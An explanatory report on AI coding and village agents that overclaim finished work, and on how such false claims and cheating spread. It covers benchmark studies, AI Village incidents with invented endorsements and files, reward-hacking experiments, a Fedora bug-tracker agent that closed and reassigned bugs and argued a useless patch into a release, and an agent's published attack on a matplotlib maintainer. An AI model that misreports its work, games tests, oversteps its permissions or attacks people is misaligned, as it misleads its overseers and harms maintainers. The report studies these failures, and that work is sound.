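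Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.6% of the episodes. Only broken instructions (38.3%) and misread intentions (27.0%) were more common, and an episode could have more than one label. In one case, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was finished and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete, but the developer immediately hit a database error because a column was missing.

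The 22.6% is a share of failures, not sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, which would affect at most 18% of sessions even if each occurred in a different one.

By the study's definition, the objection always came from a developer. Only 9.3% of episodes, across all types, had a resolution recorded in the logs. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5% of cases, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Tang and colleagues don't give a separate breakdown for false reports.

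The study also found that false reports made up a growing share of failures over time. The overall failure rate was falling, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The trend was not statistically significant when command-line sessions and code-editor sessions were analysed separately.

### When nobody objects

That count excludes false reports that no one challenged. The developer may have fixed the problem without comment or never noticed it. To find such cases, Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports, each from a different SWE-chat session, whether or not anyone had complained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier log, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and more than one in 100 of those.

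The 37.2% share is about twice the 18% ceiling from the larger study, even though it covers only one report per session. The samples and definitions differ, but the gap suggests that many false reports pass without comment. The true share in the sample could be higher, because the researchers did not count claims they could not confirm or refute from the logs.

Few of these agents seem to have invented work from nothing. In a separate set of 339 false claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted, only 13 (4%) misstated whether, when or how the agent had acted, while 69% overstated what real work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged. Checking only whether the tests had run would not have revealed the error.

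Correcting such a report took a median of three more messages from the user and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time. In a shared project, the maintainer would send those messages without the log that the researchers used to determine whether the report was true.

### Comparing the rates

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims of success with the final contents of a database, on tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

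| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a complete review | All runs | 35.9% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a complete review | Runs that left a file untouched | 52.8% |
| Advani | Claims of success | Failed tasks, for agents that signal completion | 75.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Objections to a false report | All failures that drew an objection | 22.6% |
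| Yang and colleagues | Reports with an unfaithful claim | All work reports sampled | 37.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Unfaithful claims | Claims the log could settle | About 20% |

The last figure is an estimate based on the accuracy figures the researchers published for their detector. It is lower than 37.2% because most claims are true even in a report that contains a false one.

The similarity between 35.9% and 37.2% is a coincidence. OverclaimBench measures what agents do when a task is long and they can skip part of it unnoticed, which is useful for comparing models or testing a remedy. The sample of ordinary reports measures how often a developer receives a report with something false in it. That is closer to what a maintainer needs to know, but the sample comes from developers who chose to publish their sessions and were present to object. Neither study sampled unsupervised agents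 working in strangers' projects.

Short tasks can produce much lower rates. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small repositories, each with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a problem, because an agent that did this 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of never doing it in 12 runs.

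### Errors by the judge

A judging model can also make mistakes. Advani found that such models treat confident closing language as evidence of success, and false reports contain that kind of language. OverclaimBench reduces this risk by giving the judge a list of files the agent did not touch. The researchers ran each of the 774 judgments eight times, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a report had falsely claimed completeness or only failed to mention the gap. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still be making the same mistake every time.

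Yang and colleagues compared automatic judgments with their own labels. With a simple prompt to find unfaithful claims, GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. A detector they built around the same model, with instructions on which kinds of discrepancy to look for, caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. A study that used the simple prompt would therefore miss many unfaithful claims and wrongly flag some faithful ones.

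Findings of overclaiming need checking, even when there are few of them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and reported 15 provisional findings of overclaiming, two of which a review overturned. In one of those two cases, the agent had said at the start of its message that the functions were not implemented.

### Models released in September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both report improvement in the models they released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading final reports. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour,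 and warns that the coding rates won't match those in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives a rate out of a much broader total. An automatic classifier checked training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.18% of the new model's episodes and 0.59% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The rates for other recent Claude models were between 0.16% and 0.30%, so most of the improvement came before this release.

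Anthropic's classifier flagged the older Claude Fable 5 in 0.20% of all its training episodes, but the model falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, and its total includes every episode in which the model did the work and had nothing to misreport. OverclaimBench uses long tasks that agents often leave unfinished, and it checks the log for every file.

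In Anthropic's other tests, the new model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had completed a task. But it was more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when it was instructed to and the harm seemed low. Whether an agent makes a false report may therefore depend on its operator's instructions as well as on the model.

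## How does one agent's false claim become a group's belief?

A false work report misleads the person who reads it. If other agents read it too, they may copy it into their notes, repeat it to outsiders and plan around it. "Belief" here means only that agents record, repeat and act on a claim. Several well-documented cases come from the AI Village.

### Watching agents in the AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, started the village in April 2025. It began with four agents running two hours a day and had grown to 27 running eight hours a day when Kozobarich described it in 2026. The models come from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and memory file, and they all share a group chat. The organisers set an open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity, and mostly leave the agents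 alone for one to three weeks.

Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, calls it closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. An incident there can show that a behaviour happens, and often how, but not how common it is or whether it would have happened without the other agents. The organisers also choose which episodes to write up, and a model writes some of their published summaries. One of these summaries, in AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), reports that the agents' emails to charities received no responses, although they received at least two.

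### A refusal that became an endorsement

Both replies came from the charity Heifer International. In October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether a person qualifies for benefits, and the village's Claude agents began emailing charities about it. Tekofsky and Kozobarich each document part of what happened next.

1. Heifer turned the tool down twice, in separate messages to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich thinks the refusal was probably automated.
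2. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool". Heifer had written only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.
3. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined, but also that it had "validated" the tool, which gave them "social proof" (evidence that other people trust a product).
4. The agents wrote this into memory as something that all future outreach should include.
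5. The claim grew with repetition. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and later that a senior director had tested it. It also credited Heifer with a test of the tool's loading speed that another agent, o3, had run. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and invented one or two more charities that were about to.

By the end, the agents were telling charities that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%.

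Sonnet 4.5's misreading in step 2 was an ordinary mistake by one agent, but in step 3 it spread to the group. Opus 4.1 had understood its own refusal correctly, so it could have stopped the mistake. Instead, it kept both the correct and mistaken versions in memory and eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

Over two weeks the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing false statements. They had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person, which limited the damage. The organisers later told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

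Those 300 emails include a second campaign, from November, in which the agents promoted a daily word puzzle to games journalists and podcasters. This time they had no misread refusal to build on. Most of them were accurate at first and began inventing things after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers used the puzzle as a warm-up, and Haiku 4.5 claimed that healthcare organisations had deployed it nationwide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until then one of the village's more truthful agents, made up testimonials and usage figures. So the Claude agents would exaggerate even without a shared false belief. Being in a group explains why they all told the same story about Heifer, but they probably exaggerated because they had been given something to promote.

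Not every agent went along with the false claims. Tekofsky found all seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails truthful. Seven emails may be too few to show that it would have stayed accurate, since most of the Claude agents also began the puzzle campaign accurately. However, GPT-5 also sent seven, and those contained both the Heifer claim and invented endorsements.

### The mailing list that never existed

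In an earlier case, from the spring of 2025, four agents were organising a party in San Francisco for *Resonance*, a story they had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". After that, an agent that searched for the list could find a file with the right name and conclude that its contents had gone missing.

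All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contents. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) records that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a file's contents, so these were fabrications too. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, but produced a list of the agents and their helpdesk.

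Several people told the agents that the file had never existed, but the agents kept searching. An organiser also wrote to them that no sign-ups had been lost, and that one of them had probably hallucinated the idea before they all recorded it. The agents eventually accepted this. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes the organisers' retrospective, which attributes the episode to "sycophantic agreement" and estimates that the agents lost more than eight hours. They ran for two hours a day, so this was all the time they had in those four days.

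Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode, although in that account the search lasts one day. The agents took the human correction as gaslighting, an attempt to make them doubt their own memories. They treated their logs of searching for the document and discussing it as proof that it existed. In a village history written later, Claude Opus 4.5 praised the agents for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements".

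During the preparations for the same party, o3 made another false claim, but this one did not spread. It had put itself in charge, and people in the chat called for a vote on whether it should stay in charge. When they asked for the result, o3 made up a count in its own favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the actual votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3. Any agent could check the original votes, which was not true of the mailing list.

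### A confession that the group stopped believing

Having a record isn't always enough. In March 2026 the agents built a role-playing game under rules set out in AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026). Each morning every agent privately rolled a die. Any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the game unnoticed. The others could call a meeting and vote a suspect out.

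One day Claude Sonnet 4.5 posted a routine progress update saying it had rolled a one. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Sonnet denied it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message. Opus 4.5 had been right, but it apologised for "amplifying unverified information", and by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records.

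The rules required saboteurs to hide their role, so Sonnet's denial was fair play and is weak evidence of how it would behave at work. The other agents are harder to excuse, because they could read the log and stopped relying on it because one agent sounded sure.

The group also made the opposite mistake and believed evidence that didn't exist. Technical problems had made GPT-5 unusually quiet, and DeepSeek-V3.2 became suspicious of it. DeepSeek assigned the letters E and G to the irregular spacing in one of GPT-5's scripts and announced that it had found a hidden "EGG". AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that every other agent voted with DeepSeek, and that GPT-5 apologised even though it was never a saboteur.

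After a technical failure, the agents voted out Claude Code as well. The next day, an organiser explained that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but decided their vote should stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

### Why repetition looks like proof

Some of the damage happens as a claim passes from one agent to another, or from one session's notes to the next. Suppose each hand-off has a 95% chance of keeping a claim accurate. If ten hand-offs are independent of one another, the chance that the claim survives all of them is

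0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about four claims in ten go wrong even though each step is quite reliable.

Real hand-offs are not independent, because the same model, or a similar one, often does the summarising each time. Suppose a model always passes on 95% of claims correctly and always garbles the other 5%, such as polite refusals. After ten hand-offs, 95% of claims are still accurate, compared with 60% if the errors were independent. But every agent running on that model garbles the same 5% in the same way, so a second agent would repeat the error instead of correcting it. Errors can also consistently favour one side. Each change to the Heifer claim made it more flattering, because the agents were using it to persuade people. Someone can also correct a claim during a hand-off by going back to the original, as Sonnet did with the votes.

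Agents running the same model can agree without talking to each other. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 independently gave their branch (a working copy of the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent. Suppose an agent gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A colleague who is four times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one then confirms it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If two more equally reliable colleagues check separately and also confirm it, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if those two only read the first colleague's message and repeated it, the probability should stay at 50%. The village agents often behaved as though this kind of repetition was independent confirmation.

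Agents can reach the right conclusion and still mistake agreement for independent confirmation. Kozobarich points to a case from the experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. Both had relied on the same sign of identity, which the attacker might have compromised, but they counted their agreement as a second check.

Human corrections are at a disadvantage because agents reread their memory files every session, whereas a correction arrives once, as one chat message among many, and lasts only if the agents write it down. They may also record it in a way that fits what they already believe. floomf2653's *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* describes a later dispute over whether Claude Opus 4.6 should repay someone. Another agent, GLM-5.2, called the messages about it a "pressure campaign", and the agents stored them in memory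 under that label. The next day, Opus 4.5 was confused to find its own earlier messages, in which it had written that Opus 4.6 needed to repay the money in full.

Still, agents sometimes accept a correction immediately. For weeks they celebrated beating the previous year's fundraising total, which they believed was $232. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports that when an organiser told them the true figure was $1,984, they adopted it and raised their target. They may have accepted it more easily because the organiser gave them a replacement figure and nothing in their logs seemed to contradict it.

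Newer models may also start fewer of these chains. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* says that GPT-5.2 has not invented resources the way o3 invented a phone and a budget.

### Experiments on false group memories

In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested how a group influences agents under controlled conditions. They named the result after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. In the original example, people remembered Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s.

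The researchers gave 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then joined a discussion in which the other agents all argued for the same wrong answer, and answered again. In some groups the others simply agreed with each other. In others they had roles: one introduced the false answer, one added invented details, one stressed that everybody agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before agreeing. The researchers tested every model both immediately after the discussion and in a new conversation with only a summary of the old one, much as an agent relies on its memory file.

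The main measure was the share of a model's originally correct answers that became wrong after the discussion. If a model got 100 questions right on its own and then got 46 of those wrong, its rate was 46%.

| Model | Wrong when alone | Correct answers lost after simple agreement | Correct answers lost after simple agreement, working from a summary | Correct answers lost after a group with roles |
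|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 40% | 34% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 46% | 37% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 67% | 48% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32% | 53% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45% | 62% | 85% | 99% |

All 13 models lost correct answers. Summarising usually weakened the false memory. It nearly erased the memory in GPT-5, but Claude 3.5 Haiku kept most of it, and in Llama 3.1-8B it grew stronger. The paper also gives rates for groups with roles followed by a summary, but these don't fit its other figures. For GPT-5, it reports a loss of 1.67%, which could raise the error rate to about 19% at most, but it reports an error rate of 39%.

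Adding agents did not always make a group more persuasive. When the others simply agreed, their influence rose with group size and levelled off at about seven agents. Groups with roles were most persuasive with six agents. When they had nine or more, the model made fewer errors than it had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a large and well-coordinated group looked suspicious.

These conditions were harsher than those in the village. Every other agent pushed the same prepared falsehood, the model could not look anything up, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The experiment shows that a group can overturn what a model already knows, but not how often a group of honest agents will do so.

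Making agents more sceptical of each other can help them resist false claims, but it can also lead them to wrong answers when the group is right. Telling GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first, and to demand good reasons for changing it, reduced its losses after simple agreement from 46% to 18%. But when Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model only on examples of resisting the group, it gave up 38.5% of its correct answers in discussions where the others were right. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced that to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most of the false stories.

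The agents should not have trusted DeepSeek when it claimed to have found eggs in the spacing, but in an experiment by Anthropic, agents needed to trust a colleague who disagreed with the majority. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while each agent also held private facts that pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other Claude models in only 17% to 36%.

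### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the spread of a bad action rather than a false claim. The 17 experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again for each round it took part in. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the answer the faulty test expected.

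In most of the experiments, the agents ran on GPT-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid measured cheating rather than belief, and an agent can copy the trick without believing anything false. It may understand that the test is wrong but take the word "accepted" as permission, or it may simply have learned a method that works. Memory also seems to have played a different part than it did with the Heifer claim, which survived because agents had written it into their notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time in the same conversation,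 compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the habit mostly didn't carry over through the notes.

The experiments show that cheating can spread from a single example. Vaid placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work carried an "accepted" label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The results depend heavily on the model, however. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

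An honest agent could slow the spread by naming the faulty test in the team chat, but the timing of the warning mattered a lot. After such a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

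## What happens when invented fixes and reports reach a software project?

In software projects, a maintainer reads each proposed change before accepting it, a safeguard that the AI Village lacked. That safeguard failed in May 2026 at Fedora, a free operating system based on Linux, when an agent got a useless fix into its installer.

Fedora's developers build the system largely from programs written by other projects, which they call "upstream". When one of these programs has a bug, the upstream developers fix their code, and a Fedora package maintainer then has to bring the fix into Fedora. Fedora tracks its own side of this work in its bug tracker, Bugzilla.

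### The agent in Fedora's bug tracker

Most of what is known comes from two places: messages that Adam Williamson, of Fedora's quality assurance team, posted to Fedora's mailing lists, and Joe Brockmeier's report for the Linux news site LWN, *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026). The Bugzilla account belonged to an occasional contributor who had used it since at least 2016. Its activity in January 2026 looked normal. Williamson dates the first suspicious change to 7 April, when the account altered the severity and priority of a bug for no obvious reason. (The next sentence of the message implies 27 April, so one of the dates is probably a typing error.)

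Starting on 12 May, the account assigned bugs to itself dozens of times. In Fedora's tracker, the assignee should be someone who can fix the package, usually its maintainer. As far as Williamson could tell, the account's owner maintained none of the packages concerned. Anyone who looked up one of these bugs would have thought the right person was dealing with it.

The account also closed bugs too early, as soon as it had proposed a fix upstream or the upstream project had merged one, although Fedora's users still had the fault. Closing these bugs was a kind of overclaiming, because Fedora has a separate status, POST, for bugs with a fix that has not yet reached Fedora.

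The agent closed other bugs as "not a bug", with comments that Williamson judged to be machine-written. Some comments just repeated what the reporter had written. In one, the agent stated that a problem was definitely in the firmware (the software built into a device) and told the reporter to install a driver from an outside repository. Williamson considered this advice difficult and possibly harmful.

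### The fix that fixed nothing

The agent also sent pull requests to upstream projects, including Anaconda, Fedora's installer. It described one Anaconda pull request as a fix for a bug that made installation fail, but the change had no apparent connection with that failure. With the patch, if a user entered the setting `split_lock_detect` when starting the installer, Anaconda would copy it to the installed system. The setting controls how the Linux kernel, the core of the system, responds to a certain inefficient use of memory.

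The maintainers objected, and the agent answered with more justifications until they merged the change. Eric Sandeen, another developer on Fedora's list, later took a quick look at the kernel code and found that it already used the "warn" setting by default. He couldn't tell where the claim about avoiding a crash had come from, "other than a hallucination, of course".

The change itself probably did little harm, since it affected only people who had chosen the setting. The explanation was false, as in many of the responses that Dasu and colleagues collected. But a useless fix can still do harm, because the project may treat the original bug as solved.

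Anaconda 45.5, released on 26 May, contained two of the agent's pull requests. The next day Williamson wrote to the account's owner, copying Fedora's development and testing lists. According to AI Beat (2026), another contributor, Yanko Kaneti, had noticed the odd Bugzilla changes and raised the alarm. In his friendly message, Williamson thanked the owner for trying to help and asked for the agent to be made "substantially less autonomous", with a knowledgeable person reviewing its comments and status changes.

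By 28 May the Anaconda team had reverted the changes in its code. Martin Kolman, a team member, suggested withdrawing version 45.5 as a precaution. AI Beat dates the corrected release, 45.6, to 2 June, a week after the faulty one.

The cleanup required more than a revert. Williamson reviewed all of the account's Bugzilla activity from that year, corrected each affected bug and warned the other projects that had received pull requests. An administrator removed the account from its Fedora groups so it could no longer reassign or close bugs. The GitHub account behind the Anaconda change has disappeared, and GitHub now shows its comments under the placeholder name "ghost", which makes the agent's full history hard to reconstruct.

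### Nobody knows who ran it

Within an hour and a half of his first message, Williamson received a private reply in the owner's name. It said that someone had stolen the owner's credentials and that the owner had not been running the agent. A public message repeated this and added that the owner was back in control of both the GitHub and Fedora accounts. It also named an "official" GitHub account and said that a codeword would mark anything the owner had personally verified. The message included the codeword, so anyone who read it could have used it.

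Williamson noticed that the GitHub account was only an hour old. The new emails also differed from the owner's earlier ones in style and technical headers, and he suspected that a language model had written or helped write them. He set out three possibilities: the owner was telling the truth, the owner had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled the owner's email and was writing the replies. Williamson said he couldn't determine which was true, and apologised for having to mention the second.

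Some later coverage presents the account compromise as more certain than the evidence allows. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* states as fact that the account was hijacked. LWN's later summary, reposted in Tux Machines' *Distributions and Operating Systems Leftovers* (2026), still calls the compromise "alleged". Login records or the agent's session transcript might show whether it happened, but the mailing-list threads contain neither.

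The purpose is just as unclear. Perhaps somebody told an agent to fix Fedora bugs and didn't supervise it, which would explain the mix of useful-looking patches and clumsy administration. Williamson found nothing that looked "outright *malicious*". An agent that assigns itself dozens of bugs also draws attention, which an attacker would normally avoid.

Alternatively, somebody may have been using the agent to build trust before an attack. Kolman pointed out that the early stage of such an attack could look the same. In the xz case, discovered in 2024, a contributor spent about two years gaining the trust of a small compression project and then planted a back door in it. Harmless patches are therefore weak evidence that a contributor means no harm. Kolman did not claim that this had happened at Fedora.

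AI Beat does claim it, arguing that the agent chose sensitive targets: an installer, a tool that grants administrator rights on the LXQt desktop, and a program for submitting packages to openSUSE's build service. But AI Beat's list of five projects also includes an image viewer and an audio processor, which are much less useful to an attacker. The agent may simply have chosen projects with open bugs. However, Williamson found the pull requests by following links from Fedora's bug reports, so he would have missed any unrelated to those reports.

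Carelessness seems the more likely explanation, though not by enough to rule out the other. Either the account's owner or someone who stole the account could have let an agent use it without much of a plan. In both cases, the agent invented a reason for the patch, and an operator left it free to defend that reason in public.

### Why the reviewers gave in

The contributor's long history probably helped the agent in Bugzilla, where the account had permission to change other people's bugs. It helped less with the Anaconda installer, because the pull request came from a different account on GitHub. Kolman recalled that it "initially looked like a new eager contributor", so Anaconda's reviewers were judging a newcomer mainly by the patch and the conversation.

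Williamson wrote that the agent's justifications "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". It's FOSS retold this as a maintainer giving in under a barrage of replies. In Kolman's calmer account, the replies became a bit strange after a while but remained plausible, and the agent neither picked arguments nor ignored questions. The maintainers may have given in less because of pressure than because they had little reason to refuse a contributor who answered every question politely.

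An agent can answer objections with almost no effort. If it takes ten seconds to reply, and the maintainer needs twenty minutes to read the reply, compare it with the code and write back, then after six rounds the agent has spent one minute and the maintainer two hours on a tiny change. The next round will take the maintainer another twenty minutes whether the patch is good or bad. If the change looks harmless, merging it is an easy way to end the discussion. Closing the pull request would also end it, but that can cause other problems, as it did for the matplotlib maintainer.

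The Context (2026) argues that sending work back to a human contributor is effective because the contributor fears rejection and a damaged reputation. Human contributors also get tired, and one who doubts a patch may drop it after a reviewer's second objection. An agent can keep going for as long as its operator pays for it, so its persistence isn't evidence of confidence or care.

More discussion was unlikely to help, because the agent could keep writing plausible replies. Sandeen made more progress by checking one of its factual claims against the kernel's code. A reviewer could also have tried to reproduce the installation failure with and without the patch. Both checks take time and skill, but their results don't depend on how well the contributor writes.

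Reviewing pull requests one at a time also hid the larger pattern. Each project's maintainers saw a few patches with reasonable descriptions, but someone watching Bugzilla could see one account changing bug reports for many packages it didn't maintain. Fedora has since required its most privileged packagers to use two-factor login, which helps only if the credentials really were stolen.

### An agent whose patches were good enough

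Maintainers also sometimes accept work from undisclosed agents. In February 2026 the security company Socket described a GitHub account called Kai Gritun, which had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories in its first two weeks. Maintainers merged some of them, including changes to Nx, a widely used tool for building software. The account's GitHub profile did not disclose that it belonged to an agent, but this became clear when the agent emailed a maintainer, introduced itself as an autonomous AI and offered to contribute.

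The 103 pull requests come to more than seven a day, but barely more than one per repository. A typical maintainer therefore saw one ordinary-looking patch from a new contributor. An agent that sent all 103 to the same project would have been much easier to spot.

Merging is imperfect evidence of quality, since Anaconda's maintainers merged a patch that didn't work. But the Kai Gritun patches went to many projects with separate reviewers, who are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. The case is therefore evidence against treating undisclosed automation as a sign of bad work. It also supports Kolman's worry, because a patient attacker would want a record of accepted patches, and an agent can now build one in two weeks.

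### False security reports, and then a flood of true ones

A false security report can harm a project even if no code is merged, because maintainers have to investigate it even when they expect to find nothing. Most available counts don't separate reports by autonomous agents from those that people copied out of a chatbot, but the work for maintainers is much the same.

The best-known figures come from curl. Daniel Stenberg reported that the share of its bug bounty reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. If each report takes as long to check as before, reviewers now spend more than three times as long for each real vulnerability they find.

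In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. By then the project had received twenty submissions that year. Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of January, hoping to remove the incentive to submit unchecked reports.

The quality of reports then improved quickly, at least in some large projects. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in the spring that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to around ten a week over the following year, with machine-written junk making up the increase. From the beginning of 2026 the list received five to ten a day, and most of them were correct. Stenberg also reported less junk at curl, but more reports in total.

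Ending curl's rewards may have discouraged some of the worst submissions there, but it can't explain the improvement at the kernel, whose security list doesn't pay for reports. Better models and tools are the more likely cause. A model that can run a program and try to trigger the suspected fault can discard its own bad guesses before a maintainer sees them.

More accurate reports reduce the work per real flaw, but not necessarily the total. Five to ten reports a day is 35 to 70 a week. If each took two to eight hours to check, the kernel's developers would need 70 to 560 hours a week, even if every report were true. Experienced developers can probably deal with many of them faster, but Tarreau said the team had to bring in more maintainers. The team had also begun to see duplicates every day, as different people with similar tools found the same bug.

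Smaller projects may not have seen the same improvement. The floods of reports that Axios described suggest that poor submissions are still common. Maintainers with no security team have to sort the good reports from the poor ones themselves. Both now tend to be well written, so rejecting reports quickly, which once saved time, has become riskier.

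## Why do agents misread a community's rules and the people in it?

The agent that got a useless patch into Fedora's installer was polite, which probably helped. Three months earlier, another agent published an article attacking a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib after he immediately closed its pull request. The code may well have worked, but the agent was wrong about the purpose of the task, the reason for the refusal and the maintainer's motives.

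### A task meant for newcomers

In February 2026, the issue tracker for matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month, contained a suggestion for a small speed improvement. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, notes that the issue carried the label "Good first issue". Projects put this label on easy jobs so that new contributors can learn to set up the code, run the tests and answer a review. This experience is often worth more to the project than the patch, because the contributor may stay to do harder work.

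An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun took the job. According to its own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it swapped one function for a faster one in three places where it judged the swap safe. This cut the time for a test call by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. A program would have to make about 134,000 such calls to save one second.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer Matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request, explaining that the issue was for human contributors. On his blog, The Shamblog, he calls the closure routine. Matplotlib had adopted its rule about a responsible human in response to a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. Its *Contributing guide* also says that experience with the library helps newcomers understand why things are the way they are. A patch alone doesn't show that anyone has this understanding.

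The agent then searched GitHub for Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It published the article on its website and linked to it from the closed pull request. The agent said that everything from the pull request to the public fight took two hours.

The agent later published an apology. The blogger DeepakNess quotes it as promising to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". That suggests the agent hadn't read matplotlib's policy, although an agent's explanation of its own mistake may be wrong too. The attack stayed online after the apology.

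### What was false and what was hostile

Shambaugh complained that the article presented hallucinated details as truth and that it attacked his character. These faults are different because anyone can compare a factual claim with the project's records, while a claim about motive is much harder to check. A contributor is also free to think badly of a maintainer's decision.

| What the article or the log says | Kind of claim | How well it holds up |
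|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the pull request without a technical review | Fact | Apparently true. Under the project's rule, the quality of the code didn't matter unless a human would answer for it. |
| The agent's patch gave a 36% speed-up, while one of Shambaugh's gave 25% | Fact | The 36% matches the agent's timings. But the percentages come from different changes, so they don't show which was worth more. |
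| Shambaugh decided that AI agents aren't welcome | Fact | Misleading. An unsupervised agent was unwelcome, but under the project's rule. The rule asks for a responsible human, which leaves room for code written with AI. |
| He was a hypocrite, because the project had merged similar patches from him | Interpretation | Doesn't follow. He is a human who can explain his patches, so he met the rule. |
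| He asked himself what his value was if an AI could do this | Fabrication | The article puts this thought in quotation marks and gives no source. |
| He acted out of insecurity, to protect his "little fiefdom" | Interpretation | The article offers no evidence beyond the refusal itself. |

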